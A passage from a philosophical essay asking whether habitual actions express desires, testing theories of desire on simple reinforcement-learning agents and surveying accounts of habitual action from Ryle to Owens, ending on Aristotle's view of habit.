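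On this account, the learner wants food while the food is good, and this desire explains how it learned to press. Just after devaluation, food would no longer strengthen anything the learner does, so the learner no longer wants it. Its pressing then expresses desire only in the weakest sense, which is that a past desire formed the habit. The frozen policy can no longer learn from any outcome, so its pressing expresses desire only in this sense even while the food is good.

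Butlin mainly objects that Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet assigns each category a probability for a given picture, and an algorithm then adjusts its connections to make the correct label more likely next time. If a certain pattern of activity occurs in the network when it receives pictures of pandas, training will make that pattern cause the answer "panda" because it occurs with pandas. AlexNet then meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin finds it implausible that it pursues any goal.

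Unlike AlexNet, whose answers don't affect which picture it sees next, a reinforcement learner changes its situation by acting, and its learning rule gives early actions credit for later rewards. Butlin therefore proposes that an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning, and that the process behind them must be sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive in this sense if it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and if its function is to promote a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. An agent can meet these conditions without predicting anything, for example by averaging the reward that followed each action and favoring the actions with the highest averages.

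Under this definition, the learner at the lever would qualify as an agent only in the longer version of the example, where it presses the lever and then has to fetch the food from a tray. In the simplest version, each press ends the task, so nothing the learner does affects the situation it faces next. Researchers call this a bandit problem, and Butlin holds that systems built to solve such problems are generally not agents. This result is odd, because having to fetch the food doesn't seem to affect whether the learner wants anything.

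In the longer version, Butlin's account says the learner's goal is greater reward over time rather than food. Devaluation leaves this goal unchanged but makes pressing a bad way to pursue it, so the account counts the pressing as a mistake. Butlin adds that his use of "goal" doesn't correspond to the psychologists' distinction between goal-directed and habitual behavior. His account therefore can't settle whether the learner wants food.

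Butlin's account of agency also covers a frozen policy, one that no longer learns, provided it was learned through reinforcement learning in a suitable task. Butlin considers restricting agency to systems that can still learn, but prefers to say that an action is an output with the right kind of cause, and past training still causes the frozen policy's outputs. If an engineer trains a second network to copy the first one's choices by giving it the correct answers, that network isn't an agent, even if it behaves identically.

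Critics object that what a thing wants or does now shouldn't depend on its distant past. Butlin accepts that even a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first. He argues that theories based only on present causes have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from a reinforcement learner, since neither does much reasoning before it responds.

History matters differently in a theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who define a desire as a state with the function of producing certain actions. Butlin explains how learning can create functions. If a feature of a system persists because of an effect it had, its function is to produce that effect. The habit of pressing persisted because it brought food, so its function is to get food, and it keeps that function after devaluation, as a failing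 heart still has the function of pumping. If having such a function is enough for desire, the learner and the frozen policy still want food after it has become worthless. That is hard to accept, and Butlin distinguishes the functions of a system's parts from the goals of the whole system.

### Reward and expected value

Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's idea into a full theory, which he later defended with Nomy Arpaly. They hold that to desire P intrinsically, or for its own sake, is to use one's capacity to represent P "to constitute P as a reward". Tan explains this as a tendency to contribute to a learning signal. In people and many other animals, the signal comes from neurons that release dopamine. Schroeder and Arpaly compare identifying desires with the reward system's activity to discovering that water is H2O. On their view, people already knew desires by their usual effects, such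 as action and pleasure.

In the cached-value learner, the learning signal is the reward prediction error, r − Q. Food worth 10 raises r, and so raises the error. Once the cached value Q has reached 10, the error is zero with food and −10 without it. Food therefore still tends to raise the signal, so the learner still wants it before devaluation. Just after devaluation, r is 0 and food no longer raises the signal, so the learner keeps pressing without a current desire for food.

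Haas instead defines desiring that P as attributing "a subjective reward or expected value to P" below the level of conscious thought. Haas includes expected value because Schroeder and Arpaly's theory covers only intrinsic desires, while people also want things as means, such as grinding beans to have coffee.

The two theories therefore disagree about the learner just after devaluation. On Haas's theory, it no longer wants food but still wants to press, because pressing has an expected value of 9.375. On the reward theory, it doesn't want food, and nothing suggests that it wants to press for its own sake. The theories don't disagree in this way about the planner. It calculates the expected value of pressing from the current reward for food, so both fall to 0 together.

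The disagreement between the two theories can last indefinitely. Suppose an engineer sets the learner's learning rate to 0 while the food is still good. On the reward theory, the learner stops wanting anything, because food no longer drives any learning. On Haas's theory, it still wants to press the lever, with a strength of 9.375, however often pressing later turns out worse than expected. The frozen policy has no stored value of this kind, so neither theory attributes a desire to it.

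One can object to Haas that wanting something as a means normally depends on wanting an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers generally think that people form such desires by reasoning, consciously or not, that one thing would make another thing they want more likely. The learner did no such reasoning, and after devaluation, pressing is no longer a means to any end. Someone who wants a train ticket to attend a concert will usually stop wanting it as soon as they remember that the concert was canceled, but the learner has no way of connecting pressing to the devalued outcome.

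Haas could reply that a desire for a means sometimes outlives its end, and that people often want incompatible things. Haas thinks reward and expected value can help explain weakness of will. But a slip doesn't feel like temptation. A smoker trying to quit feels drawn to the cigarette, while the walker who takes the old turn may notice no pull toward the old house. If both want to do what they do, the theory needs another way to distinguish slips from temptation.

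The main objection to the reward theory is that it separates desire from the feelings and actions by which people normally recognize it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a creature could want sunny days without having any feelings about them or being disposed to act on that desire, as long as it learned from them in the right way. The theory can also deny that an agent has a desire when its behavior shows one. Suppose a programmer gives the planner its information about the lever and food, and it never learns from eating. It still looks ahead to the food, presses the lever to get it, and stops once it represents the food as worthless. This is a clear case of an agent wanting food, but the reward theory implies that it doesn't, because food drives no learning in it.

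It can also be unclear whether the agent itself makes something a reward. Tan applies the theory to an actor-critic program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, and concludes that such programs can plausibly have desires. Tan accepts that the program must represent something as a reward, and argues that it does. But in many programs the rule that assigns rewards is part of the environment rather than the agent. The learner at the lever might then receive a reward of 10 without representing the food. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, points out that in a simple network trained without a model, the reward changes the connections only after the network has processed the input that led to it, so the reward doesn't affect that processing.

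The reward theory also has to explain what counts as a reward in a task with several steps. If the learner presses the lever and then goes to the tray, the error after pressing is

r + max Q(tray, a′) − Q(lever, press).

The tray's cached value appears in this formula with the same sign as the reward. Reaching the tray therefore drives learning even though the tray is worth nothing in itself, and it still does so just after devaluation. Dopamine neurons similarly respond to unexpected predictors of later rewards but not to expected rewards, as Spurrett notes in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*. If driving learning is enough to make something desired, the learner wants to reach the tray for its own sake. Schroeder says his theory doesn't cover things people want merely as means, so he needs a way to distinguish rewards from predictors of reward.

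Haas suggests that philosophers might eventually replace the everyday notion of desire with reward and expected value. This would remove the dispute about the lever, because food has a reward of 0, pressing has an expected value of 9.375, and there would be no further fact to discover. That description of the learner is accurate, but people say that they and animals "want" things because they think the word marks a difference worth knowing about. With the replacement, we still wouldn't know which of the two numbers corresponds to that difference.

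### Desires as anticipated pleasure

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers describes a desire as a representation of an action or outcome "with pleasure built into it". When someone considers doing something, they imagine it and its immediate consequences. Evaluative parts of the brain respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of what the person imagines. Carruthers thinks pleasure represents how good something is for the organism's survival and reproduction, although it doesn't seem that way to the person who feels it. He also thinks pleasure can be unconscious, as when signals about sugar and fat reach the brain from the gut.

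The planner fits this account if the 10 in its model can count as pleasure. Before it acts, it represents food with that value, or with a value of 0 after devaluation. The learner doesn't represent food before it presses, so its pressing doesn't express a desire for food. But Carruthers allows a desire to be for an action, and the learner assigns a value to pressing. It is difficult to say whether that value is more like pleasure or an urge.

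Carruthers's distinction between pleasure and the urge to move suggests a way to decide which of them a cached value resembles. He thinks a desire includes both. The pleasure feeds into a decision in which the person weighs the options, whereas the urge bypasses that weighing and leads to action unless something inhibits it. The learner's cached value does take part in a comparison, 9.375 against 2. But Butlin, discussing a network that outputs a value for each available action, says that these values are more like feelings of motivation than like experiences of something as good. They are the end product of the network's evaluation and don't feed into any further thinking. The same seems true of the learner, whose cached value is closer to an urge to press than to pleasure at the thought of pressing, although the comparison makes this less certain. The frozen policy has at most an urge.

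Some experiments suggest that people and animals can be motivated without pleasure. Tan describes a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues of people addicted to heroin. From Monday to Wednesday they received a dose of morphine without being told its size. To receive it again on Thursday and Friday, they had to press a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did so for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, but not for salt water. Tan reports that subjects in a separate study rated the 3.75-milligram dose as worthless. Tan also describes rats that ate when experimenters electrically stimulated part of their brains, but showed none of the facial expressions that rats usually make when they enjoy food. Neuroscientists attribute such behavior to incentive salience, the pull that a reward or its cue can exert without pleasure.

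Carruthers could say that these people and rats had unconscious pleasure. They may have, but if he can assume unconscious pleasure whenever something motivates an animal, his theory becomes difficult to test and no longer gives a reason to exclude the learner. He could also say that the pressing and eating came from urges, so not all motivated behavior expresses desire in the sense that matters for decisions. The second reply fits habits better, because the walker doesn't seem to take any pleasure, conscious or not, in the thought of the old address.

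### Does a cached value describe the world or direct action?

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe's example is a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it should match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the world should be made to match it.

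Smith turned this into a test of how states behave. When someone has a perception with the content that not p, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to remain and dispose them to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001) quote and criticize this test in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*.

By this test, a cached value looks like a belief. It is an estimate that pressing yields 9.375 in reward. When a press brings 0, the learner lowers the estimate to 4.69 rather than trying to make it true. Just after devaluation, the estimate is wrong in the way a detective's record can be. Illness can change the reward the learner assigns to food, but failing to get food doesn't, and learning revises the cached values to fit that reward. The assignment of reward therefore resembles a desire, while the cached value resembles a belief about how well pressing serves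 that desire. This favors Schroeder and Arpaly's theory over Haas's.

An ordinary belief is supposed to need a desire before it can lead to action, but the cached value doesn't need one, because the reward the learner assigns to food plays no part in its choice. The cached value therefore seems to function as both a belief and a desire when the learner chooses. Spurrett mentions Millikan's term for states that combine the two roles, "pushmi-pullyu representations".

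Sobel and Copp think that Smith's test can't separate beliefs from desires. If the perception that not p is itself a belief, the test relies on the notion of belief it was supposed to explain. If the perception is only an appearance, a belief that p may survive it. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry. Desires can also disappear when, on Smith's test, they should remain. Sobel and Copp describe a fan who wants a football team to win but loses that desire whenever the team starts losing.

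The first difficulty doesn't arise for the learner, since a reward of 0 is just a number and needn't be called a belief. The football fan is more relevant. If a real desire can fade in response to bad results, then a cached value that falls after useless presses may still be a desire. Carruthers goes further, denying that desires have the direction of fit that philosophers usually give them. On his view, a desire can be correct or incorrect because it represents how good an option is, and only urges and intentions are directed at changing the world. He could therefore accept that the cached value of pressing is inaccurate after devaluation without concluding that it is a belief.

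Spurrett groups cached values with desires. He defines a preference as a state that ranks available actions according to the situation the agent detects, including its own condition. A dehydrated animal, for example, ranks actions that lead to water more highly. He treats preferences as a simple forerunner of desire. He argues that model-free learners can choose well this way without anything like a belief, so preferences could have evolved before beliefs.

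Spurrett calls a state belief-like if it draws on several sources of information and can guide more than one kind of behavior. The cached value of pressing changes only through pressing and guides only the choice of whether to press, so it doesn't qualify, even though it can be inaccurate. Spurrett does warn that some programs researchers call model-free are supplied with a lot of information they don't have to work out. A chess program, for instance, may receive the exact position of every piece without having to recognize any of them.

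Spurrett defines preference broadly. He says that a policy itself ranks actions as better, worse or equally good in each situation, and that an agent can have preferences without being able to learn. The frozen policy may therefore prefer pressing to grooming. If such a preference is enough for desire, it is hard to see why Oddie's man with the chip doesn't want to turn on radios. Spurrett avoids this problem by claiming only that preferences are a forerunner of desire.

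Haas (2023) argues in *The Evaluative Mind* that minds represent how things are and also represent them as better or worse. A cached value does some of both, since it estimates how much reward an action brings and ranks that action against others. It contains no information about what the reward comes from, so if it is a desire at all, it is a desire to perform the action rather than a desire for the source of the reward, such as food.

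The theories nearly all agree that the planner wants food before devaluation but not afterward. For Dretske, Schroeder and Arpaly, this holds provided that food drives some of its learning, and for Carruthers, provided that its values can count as pleasure. The table shows how the theories classify the other two agents. "Neither" means that the agent wants neither to get food nor to press.

| Theory | Learner, food still good | Learner, just after devaluation | Frozen policy, food still good | Frozen policy, just after devaluation |
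|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to bring something about | Food and pressing | Food and pressing | Food and pressing | Food and pressing |
| Disposition guided by beliefs, as in Smith and Stalnaker | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Best prediction, as in Dennett | Food, if only ordinary conditions count | Pressing at most | Food, if only ordinary conditions count | Pressing at most |
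| State with the function of producing an action | Food | Food | Food | Food |
| Dretske's receptivity to an outcome | Food | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Schroeder and Arpaly's reward theory | Food | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Haas's valuational theory | Food and pressing | Pressing | Neither | Neither |
| Carruthers's anticipated pleasure | Pressing, if its cached value counts as pleasure | Pressing, if its cached value counts as pleasure | Neither | Neither |
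| Spurrett's preferences, a forerunner of desire | Pressing | Pressing | Pressing | Pressing |

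## Whether habitual actions are intentional and done for reasons

Theorists of desire start with a state of mind and ask whether a habit involves it. Philosophers of action usually start with the behavior instead, and ask whether someone who acts out of habit acts intentionally (roughly, on purpose) and whether they do so for a reason. People who do something on purpose usually do it to get something they want, so if habitual actions are intentional, that seems to be evidence that they express desires.

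### Why habit looks like a counterexample

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that purely habitual actions are not intentional. *Habitual agency* (Owens, 2017) quotes him as saying that "an action done from pure habit is one that is not done on purpose". Ryle contrasted habits with intelligent capacities, such as a surgeon's skill. As Bermúdez and Felletti describe the contrast, a habit is a single-track disposition, meaning it shows itself in only one way. It comes from mindless drill, and each habitual action copies the ones before it. Someone exercising an intelligent capacity pays attention, notices errors and tries to do better.

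Bermúdez and Felletti think this makes habits too rigid. People pick up coffee cups out of habit, but they adjust their reach and grip to each cup, and they can type a familiar password with one hand or two. This shows that habits aren't mere copying, but not that they have a purpose, because the frozen policy could adjust its press to the height of the lever and still press for worthless food.

Donald Davidson's work made habits look even harder to classify. In 1963 he argued that an agent's reason for acting consists of a desire, or some other favorable attitude, together with a belief about how to satisfy it. He held that this reason both causes and rationalizes the action. But people often explain actions without mentioning either state. Bill Pollard's *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) gives the examples of someone who puts the kettle on in the morning "through force of habit" and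 a driver who misses a turning because she carried straight on.

A person who puts the kettle on out of habit seems to do it for a reason. On Davidson's account, acting for a reason requires a desire and a belief that cause the action. If habits work without them, the person isn't acting for a reason. Rejecting that conclusion means either changing Davidson's account or showing that desires and beliefs do cause habitual actions.

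Some psychological evidence suggests that intentions don't cause habitual actions. *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action* (Kalis and Ometto, 2019) cites a study by Ji and Wood in which past behavior predicted the actions of people with strong habits better than their stated intentions did. Felletti argues the same in a doctoral dissertation, based on what acting out of habit feels like, on slips, and on habits that conflict with the person's motives. But she thinks a habitual action is still connected to the goals that led the person to develop the habit. This supports the weakest claim about habit and desire, that a past desire formed the habit.

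Three cases help test the alternatives. In one, a driver means to turn off toward a friend's house but carries straight on toward her own. In another, which Kalis and Ometto take from the literature on habits, Soviet soldiers land in Cuba on a secret mission and march away in perfect formation. In the third, which Bermúdez and Felletti report from Asma, a patient habitually goes to physiotherapy, where the therapist moves her arm up and down. She could stop the movement whenever she liked, but she isn't the one moving her arm. A good account should explain why the arm movement isn't her action without treating the driver and the soldiers as if someone else had moved them.

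### Acting sensibly without a reason

In *Habits in action*, Pollard (2002) accepts that people often have no reason for what they do out of habit, but he denies that this makes the behavior irrational. He thinks philosophers have modeled all rational action on actions that follow deliberation. On his definition, a habitual action is repeated and automatic, but the agent controls it and is responsible for it. A person can decide not to follow a habit, but can't stop their own heart at will or suppress a knee-jerk reflex. Someone who keeps driving on the left after leaving the ferry at Calais can't escape blame by saying that it was a habit.

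Pollard's view works well for the slips. The driver and the soldiers could have stopped themselves, so Pollard can hold them responsible without finding a reason for what they did. The physiotherapy patient is a bigger problem. She can also stop her arm from moving, and having it moved is part of her habit of going to physiotherapy, so Asma argues that Pollard would have to call the movement her action. The objection seems right, because someone can be able to stop a movement without producing it, like a train passenger who can pull the emergency brake.

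Pollard also has to explain how a habit makes sense of an action if it doesn't supply a reason. As Bermúdez and Felletti summarize his answer, each habitual action is part of a larger pattern, which is part of who the person is. They object that this fits only some habits. Always putting on the left sock first, for example, has little to do with anyone's identity.

Desire has no role in this explanation. Pollard calls habit explanations non-psychological, partly because people have a special authority about their own beliefs and desires that they lack about their habits. For example, a friend may notice someone's habit of interrupting long before that person does. So although Pollard gives habitual actions a purposiveness of their own, he doesn't support the claim that a habit is a desire or argue that habits carry out other desires.

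An explanation of an action can leave out a desire that the person has. "She put the kettle on out of habit" explains why she did it without thinking, but she may also have wanted tea. To find out whether a desire for tea played any part, we would need to know whether she would still put the kettle on after she stopped liking tea, which we can't learn from the everyday explanation.

### Responding to reasons without deliberating

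Peter Railton and Nomy Arpaly instead keep Davidson's idea that reasons cause actions, and argue that a reason can do this without the agent thinking about it. Railton's examples include an experienced driver changing down a gear and a cook preparing a meal without a recipe. According to Bermúdez and Felletti, he thinks that years of learning give people fast, automatic evaluations of their situation, which they notice only as feelings. For example, someone about to tell a story may sense that the topic is making the listeners uncomfortable and stop. In 2000, Arpaly similarly argued that a person can act on an awareness of what is good about an action even if they cannot draw on that awareness in their deliberation at the time.

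If they are right, many habitual actions carry out desires the agent has now. The cook wants to make dinner, and that desire guides each step without the cook having to think about it.

Kalis and Ometto raise two objections. First, they ask what justifies assuming that unconscious reasons are present in just the cases where an action seems intentional. Second, they point out that a reason can cause behavior by accident, as in an example of Davidson's. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought makes him so nervous that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused it to loosen, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Davidson concluded that for an action to be intentional, the reason must cause it through practical reasoning. Railton can't easily adopt this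 condition, because he says that fluent agents don't deliberate and aren't aware that their reasons are affecting them.

But a condition proposed by the philosopher John Bishop also excludes the climber. The content of an intention must shape what the agent does, so that a different intention would have led to different behavior. The climber's nerves would have loosened his grip even if he had planned to cut the rope. A driver meets the condition because she changes gear differently depending on whether she wants to overtake or slow down. She doesn't have to be aware of her reasons.

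The same idea helps with the other objection. If a hidden reason guides an action, changing the reason should change the action, and an experimenter can check whether it does. This defense works for flexible habits, but those are habits only in the everyday sense. The habits that psychologists identify by devaluation fail the test, because they continue after their outcome has become worthless.

Slips raise a similar problem. The driver has a good reason to turn toward her friend's house, but her habit doesn't respond to it at the junction. Railton and Arpaly could reply that the process behind her driving usually responds to reasons and failed on this occasion. If so, the slip is a malfunction that tells us little about how habits normally work. Their approach gives the right result about the physiotherapy patient, because the therapist's decisions, rather than the patient's own reasons,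 guide her arm.

### A habit in place of a belief

In *Out of Habit*, Amaya argues that slips are not malfunctions. He disputes the principle that when people act with an intention, their beliefs about how to carry it out guide their actions. He thinks a habit can guide their actions instead.

Amaya's main example is the police killing of Oscar Grant in Oakland on January 1, 2009. The officer, Johannes Mehserle, warned Grant that he would use his taser, then drew his gun and shot him. Prosecutors argued that Mehserle meant to use the gun, and a court convicted him of manslaughter. Amaya relies on the court record and accepts that the truth about Mehserle's state of mind may be different, but he thinks the evidence points to a slip. Mehserle carried the gun on his right side and the taser on his left. He had practiced drawing the gun for many hours, whereas his taser training lasted ten hours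 and never included practice with both weapons on the belt.

Amaya argues that Mehserle's intention affected how he acted and didn't merely set off an unrelated routine, the way the climber's desire set off his nerves. Mehserle moved back first, which makes sense with a taser because it doesn't work at very close range. He also pulled the trigger only once, although officers learn to fire a gun two or three times. And his routine was related to his intention, since it was a standard way of subduing a suspect.

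Another possibility is that Mehserle briefly believed that the taser was on his right. Amaya thinks that such a belief would have affected other things he was disposed to do. For example, if he had suddenly needed his gun, he would have reached to the left, since he knew that the two weapons were on opposite sides. Studies of slips suggest that he would have been unlikely to do this, because people who slip nearly always substitute a more practiced action and rarely do something new. People who notice that they have slipped also recognize the mistake without an explanation, whereas people often defend a false belief. Warning people about a possible slip does little to prevent it. Retraining or a physical barrier works better, which suggests that the mistake doesn't come from missing or false information.

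These arguments are convincing about the kind of belief that combines freely with a person's other beliefs. They don't rule out that Mehserle had a very short-lived belief that affected only his right hand, but such a belief would explain nothing that the habit doesn't already explain.

Amaya compares a habit to a default rule. Someone who assumes that a bird can fly unless they learn otherwise doesn't need the premise that all birds fly. Likewise, a person with a habit moves directly from an intention to the usual way of carrying it out, unless a reason against it comes to mind in time. Arpaly and Schroeder had argued that habits can't rationalize actions because they have no content. Amaya accepts for the sake of argument that they have none, but says that a habit and an intention can rationalize an action together. The intention supplies the goal, and the habit's past success gives the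 person some reason to pursue it in the usual way. That reason may be a bad one, and Amaya stresses that having it doesn't excuse the action.

If Amaya is right, an action can express a desire for an outcome without an instrumental belief, which challenges the first premise of the argument that only planners want things. But his account doesn't show that the cached-value learner wants food. In his account, the person still intends to bring something about, and that intention selects the habit. Nothing in the learner corresponds to an intention to get food. His account therefore supports the claim that some habits carry out the agent's current desires, but not the claim that a habit is itself a desire.

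It also complicates the relation between slips and desires, because a slip can in one respect express the desire it frustrates. A person who follows an out-of-date map away from home is still acting on a desire to get home. The walker who turns toward the old address, unlike the map reader, has no false belief about the route, but the desire to get home still started the walk and triggered the routine for getting home. So the turn expresses that desire as a failed way of carrying it out, though only the habit explains why the walker turned toward the old house instead of the new one.

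Amaya's account can cover the driver and the soldiers in the same way. The driver intends to drive somewhere, and the soldiers intend to leave the landing site together. In each case, they act in their usual way before the relevant fact comes to mind. The physiotherapy patient intends to have treatment, and letting the therapist take her arm may be her habitual way of doing that, although the therapist is the one who moves the arm.

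Some habits are harder to explain as carrying out an intention. Kalis and Ometto describe a runner who reaches for her running shoes at nine o'clock even though she injured her knee the day before. The time alone seems to trigger this. Amaya could say that the runner intended to get on with her morning, but an intention that general would fit almost anything she might have done. The less an intention narrows down what the agent does, the weaker the case that the habit carries it out.

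### Whether a slip reveals a leftover desire

Perhaps the runner did want to run, and the desire outlasted her decision to rest. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reject a view of this kind, on which specific goals drive all human action. Their example is a professor who keeps heading for the entrance he used to use, until a barrier stops him and he chooses another way in. On the view they reject, a leftover goal of using the old entrance overrode his goal of using the new one. They suggest that people find this explanation compelling because it fits their belief in their own agency.

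That suggestion explains why people might accept the view even if it were false, but it isn't evidence against the view. The professor's behavior at the barrier is more relevant. If he had a goal of using the old entrance, we would expect him to look for a way around the barrier, or at least be reluctant to leave. Instead he goes another way as soon as he notices. Amaya similarly points out that people who slip show no sign of trying to do two things at once, and that noticing the slip in time is usually enough to prevent it.

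He contrasts this with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a printed word. If the word "red" appears in blue ink, they can't help reading it, and even those who know about the effect respond more slowly. A leftover desire should likewise continue to pull against the person's intention after they have noticed the conflict, but most slips don't. A supporter of the leftover goal could say that it disappears the moment the person notices it, but then it would have no effects beyond those of the habit.

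### Knowing what one is doing

Kalis and Ometto think the trouble starts with Davidson's assumption that reasons are causes that come before the action. They prefer the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people act intentionally if they know, without having to observe themselves, what they are doing and why. Someone who leans against a doorbell without realizing it can't say why they are ringing it, but someone chopping onions can say that the onions are for risotto and the risotto is for Christmas dinner. They only need to understand what each step is for as they do it, and don't need to have reasoned through these steps beforehand or be thinking about them while they chop.

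On this view, people can act for a reason without deliberating, so many habits are intentional. Kalis and Ometto even include the runner with the injured knee. If someone asked her why she was picking up her shoes, she could say that she wanted to go for a run. They say this makes the action intentional and done for a reason, even though it conflicts with her earlier decision. She may have changed her mind, or the question may remind her of the decision.

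A common objection is that people invent reasons after the fact. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings and then cited differences in quality that didn't exist. Kalis and Ometto reply that the shoppers were wrong about the stockings but not about what they were doing, which was choosing the pair they thought best. That seems right about the shoppers, who were told to choose the best pair, but the runner has no such instructions. Her answer might report what she wanted as she reached for the shoes, or she might infer it from the fact that people usually pick up running shoes to go running. Kalis and Ometto don't allow that people can be mistaken about the purpose of their own intentional actions, so on their view nothing else about her could show that her answer was wrong. Her answer is therefore a weak test of whether she had a desire to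 run.

Asma also uses Anscombe's idea, which explains the case of the physiotherapy patient well. The patient learns that her arm is going up by feeling it move, just as the therapist could learn it by looking. If she were raising the arm herself, she would know that without having to find out.

Slips are less straightforward. Kalis and Ometto say that the soldiers acted for a reason only if they could have said why they were marching in formation, and they suspect that the soldiers weren't aware of doing so. The driver may mistakenly think that she is on the way to her friend's house. Bermúdez and Felletti object that slips seem to be both intentional actions and mistakes, and doubt that Anscombe's view can account for both. One could answer that the driver drives intentionally but misses the turn unintentionally, because she knows that she is driving and doesn't know that she has missed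 the turn. But then the part that the habit explains, missing the turn, isn't intentional.

Where the view applies, it supports the claim that habits carry out present desires, because the agent can name something she is pursuing. It doesn't extend to the cached-value learner, which has no information about what pressing is for.

### Acting without seeing any good in it

All these philosophers except Pollard connect habitual action to some further goal. Owens argues that people can act intentionally out of habit without such a goal. In one of his examples, Chris arrives at a beach and finds that most people there are naked. He thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on. In another, a writer asks Sarah what she thought of a chapter she disliked. A lie would spare his feelings, but Sarah is used to telling the truth and does so. Owens asks us to suppose that neither sees anything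 good in what they are doing. Chris, for instance, wouldn't be embarrassed to undress. Both still make a choice and seem to act intentionally.

The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that people act intentionally only if they see some value in what they do. Owens shows the appeal of this view with a man who craves sawdust and eats it without expecting to enjoy it or even relieve the craving. Raz would doubt that the man eats it intentionally. Owens agrees that value judgments must have some control over an intentional action, but thinks they can be judgments about the habit. Sarah's answer is intentional because she would not let the habit determine her answer if she thought truthfulness had no value in itself. She doesn't have to think telling the truth will do any good this time.

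Owens also explains why a habit can outlast the purposes that led to it. Someone who adopts a policy of running every day to live longer has to reconsider if they learn that running is likely to give them a seizure. A habit of walking every day may have no such basis. Someone might have walked on Monday because the sun was shining and on Wednesday to get away from a family row. The habit doesn't depend on any single reason, so losing one doesn't undermine it. A cached value can build up in the same way, from different rewards on different occasions.

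Owens's account is less helpful with slips. Chris and Sarah would stand by what they did, whereas the driver would turn around as soon as she noticed where she was. She doesn't value driving straight home for its own sake. The soldiers might value good marching for its own sake, in which case Owens could call their marching intentional, though they would hardly approve of it on a secret mission. Owens can easily exclude the patient's arm movement, because he counts something as a habit only if the person acquired it by repeatedly choosing to do it. The patient has repeatedly chosen to go to physiotherapy, but not to raise her arm there.

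Owens calls habit "an independent motivational force" and doesn't describe it as a desire. Even so, Chris is the best support for the claim that a habit can itself be a desire. If his drawstring came loose, he would presumably tie it, and if his trunks tore, he would look for a towel. His habit draws on his beliefs about what will keep him covered, so in Michael Smith's sense he wants to stay covered, even though he sees nothing good in it. He wants the action, or the state it maintains, rather than some further result. The cached-value learner does nothing comparable when a box blocks the lever, and grooms instead.

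### Whether an intentional action expresses a desire

Even if many habitual actions are intentional, whether they express desires depends on what counts as a desire. Davidson let any favorable attitude toward an action play the role of desire. In that broad sense, Sarah wants to tell the truth simply because she has a favorable attitude toward doing so. But then calling her habit an expression of desire means only that it moved her to act intentionally. Premise 1 requires her to value some outcome of telling the truth, and in Owens's example she doesn't.

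Even when an intentional action expresses a desire for an outcome, that outcome may not be the one the action produces. On Amaya's account, Mehserle intentionally drew the weapon from his right side and pulled the trigger, but he wanted to subdue Grant with a taser, not shoot him. So even if an animal presses a lever intentionally, one would also need to know what it was trying to do to show that it wants the food.

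The philosopher Kenneth Silver describes cases in which there may be no relevant desire at all. In one that Bermúdez and Felletti report, a person who is late for an appointment resolves to get ready faster than usual, then notices that they have showered for as long as always. Silver calls this habitual weakness, and counts it as both akrasia (acting against one's better judgment) and weakness of will. Philosophers usually explain such failures by a strong desire that pulls the other way, like a smoker's desire for a cigarette. Here the person isn't tempted by anything and is just following a habit. William James may have held a similar view. According to Bromhall's *Embodied Akrasia* (2018), James's work implies that akrasia occurs when someone tries to act against a settled habit and fails.

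If Silver is right, a person can intentionally do something they have resolved not to do, without any desire to do it. In that case, an intentional action need not express a desire, at least in the sense in which desires compete with resolutions.

The length of the shower may not be intentional, however. The person washes on purpose, but they may take ten minutes only because they lose track of time. The case would then be a slip, not weakness of will. But this objection doesn't help anyone who thinks that the habit expresses a desire for a long shower, because an unintentionally long shower is even less evidence of such a desire.

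Someone who thinks that staying in the shower expresses a genuine desire could say that the person enjoyed the hot water more than they realized. That would make it an ordinary case of temptation, and we could check by turning the temperature down. If the person stays just as long under lukewarm water they dislike, enjoyment doesn't explain the delay.

Alternatively, the habit itself could be the opposing motive. The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* describes a mind with at least three partly independent decision-making systems, one of which is habitual and model-free. The resolution to hurry could then come from planning while a cached value keeps the person in the shower. On Haas's theory, that value would be a desire to go on showering, so Silver would be wrong to say that nothing opposed the resolution. On Schroeder and Arpaly's theory, it would not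 be a desire unless staying in the shower was still rewarding. Supporters of the two theories could therefore disagree about whether the person wanted to stay, even if they agreed about whether the person acted intentionally.

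## Habit as trained desire in Aristotle, Ravaisson and Dewey

A habit expresses a desire in the weakest sense when the desire produced the habit. In an older tradition, Aristotle in ancient Greece, Félix Ravaisson in nineteenth-century France and John Dewey in twentieth-century America all held that repeating an action changes what people want as well as what they do. If they are right, a habit may give a person a desire they didn't have at the start, and rewarding an agent for pressing a lever might teach it to want something.

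### How practice changes what people enjoy

In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people acquire virtues of character by habit, not by nature. Habit can't change what a thing does by nature, so throwing a stone into the air ten thousand times won't train it to rise. Virtues also differ from eyesight, which people have before they use it. People become just by doing just things, as they become lyre players by playing the lyre, and playing badly makes bad players. Through how they act in danger, people get used to feeling fear or confidence, and so become cowardly or brave.

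Aristotle calls the result *hexis*, a settled state of character. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*, *hexis* is an active condition that a person has to maintain, so it should not be equated with mindless routine.

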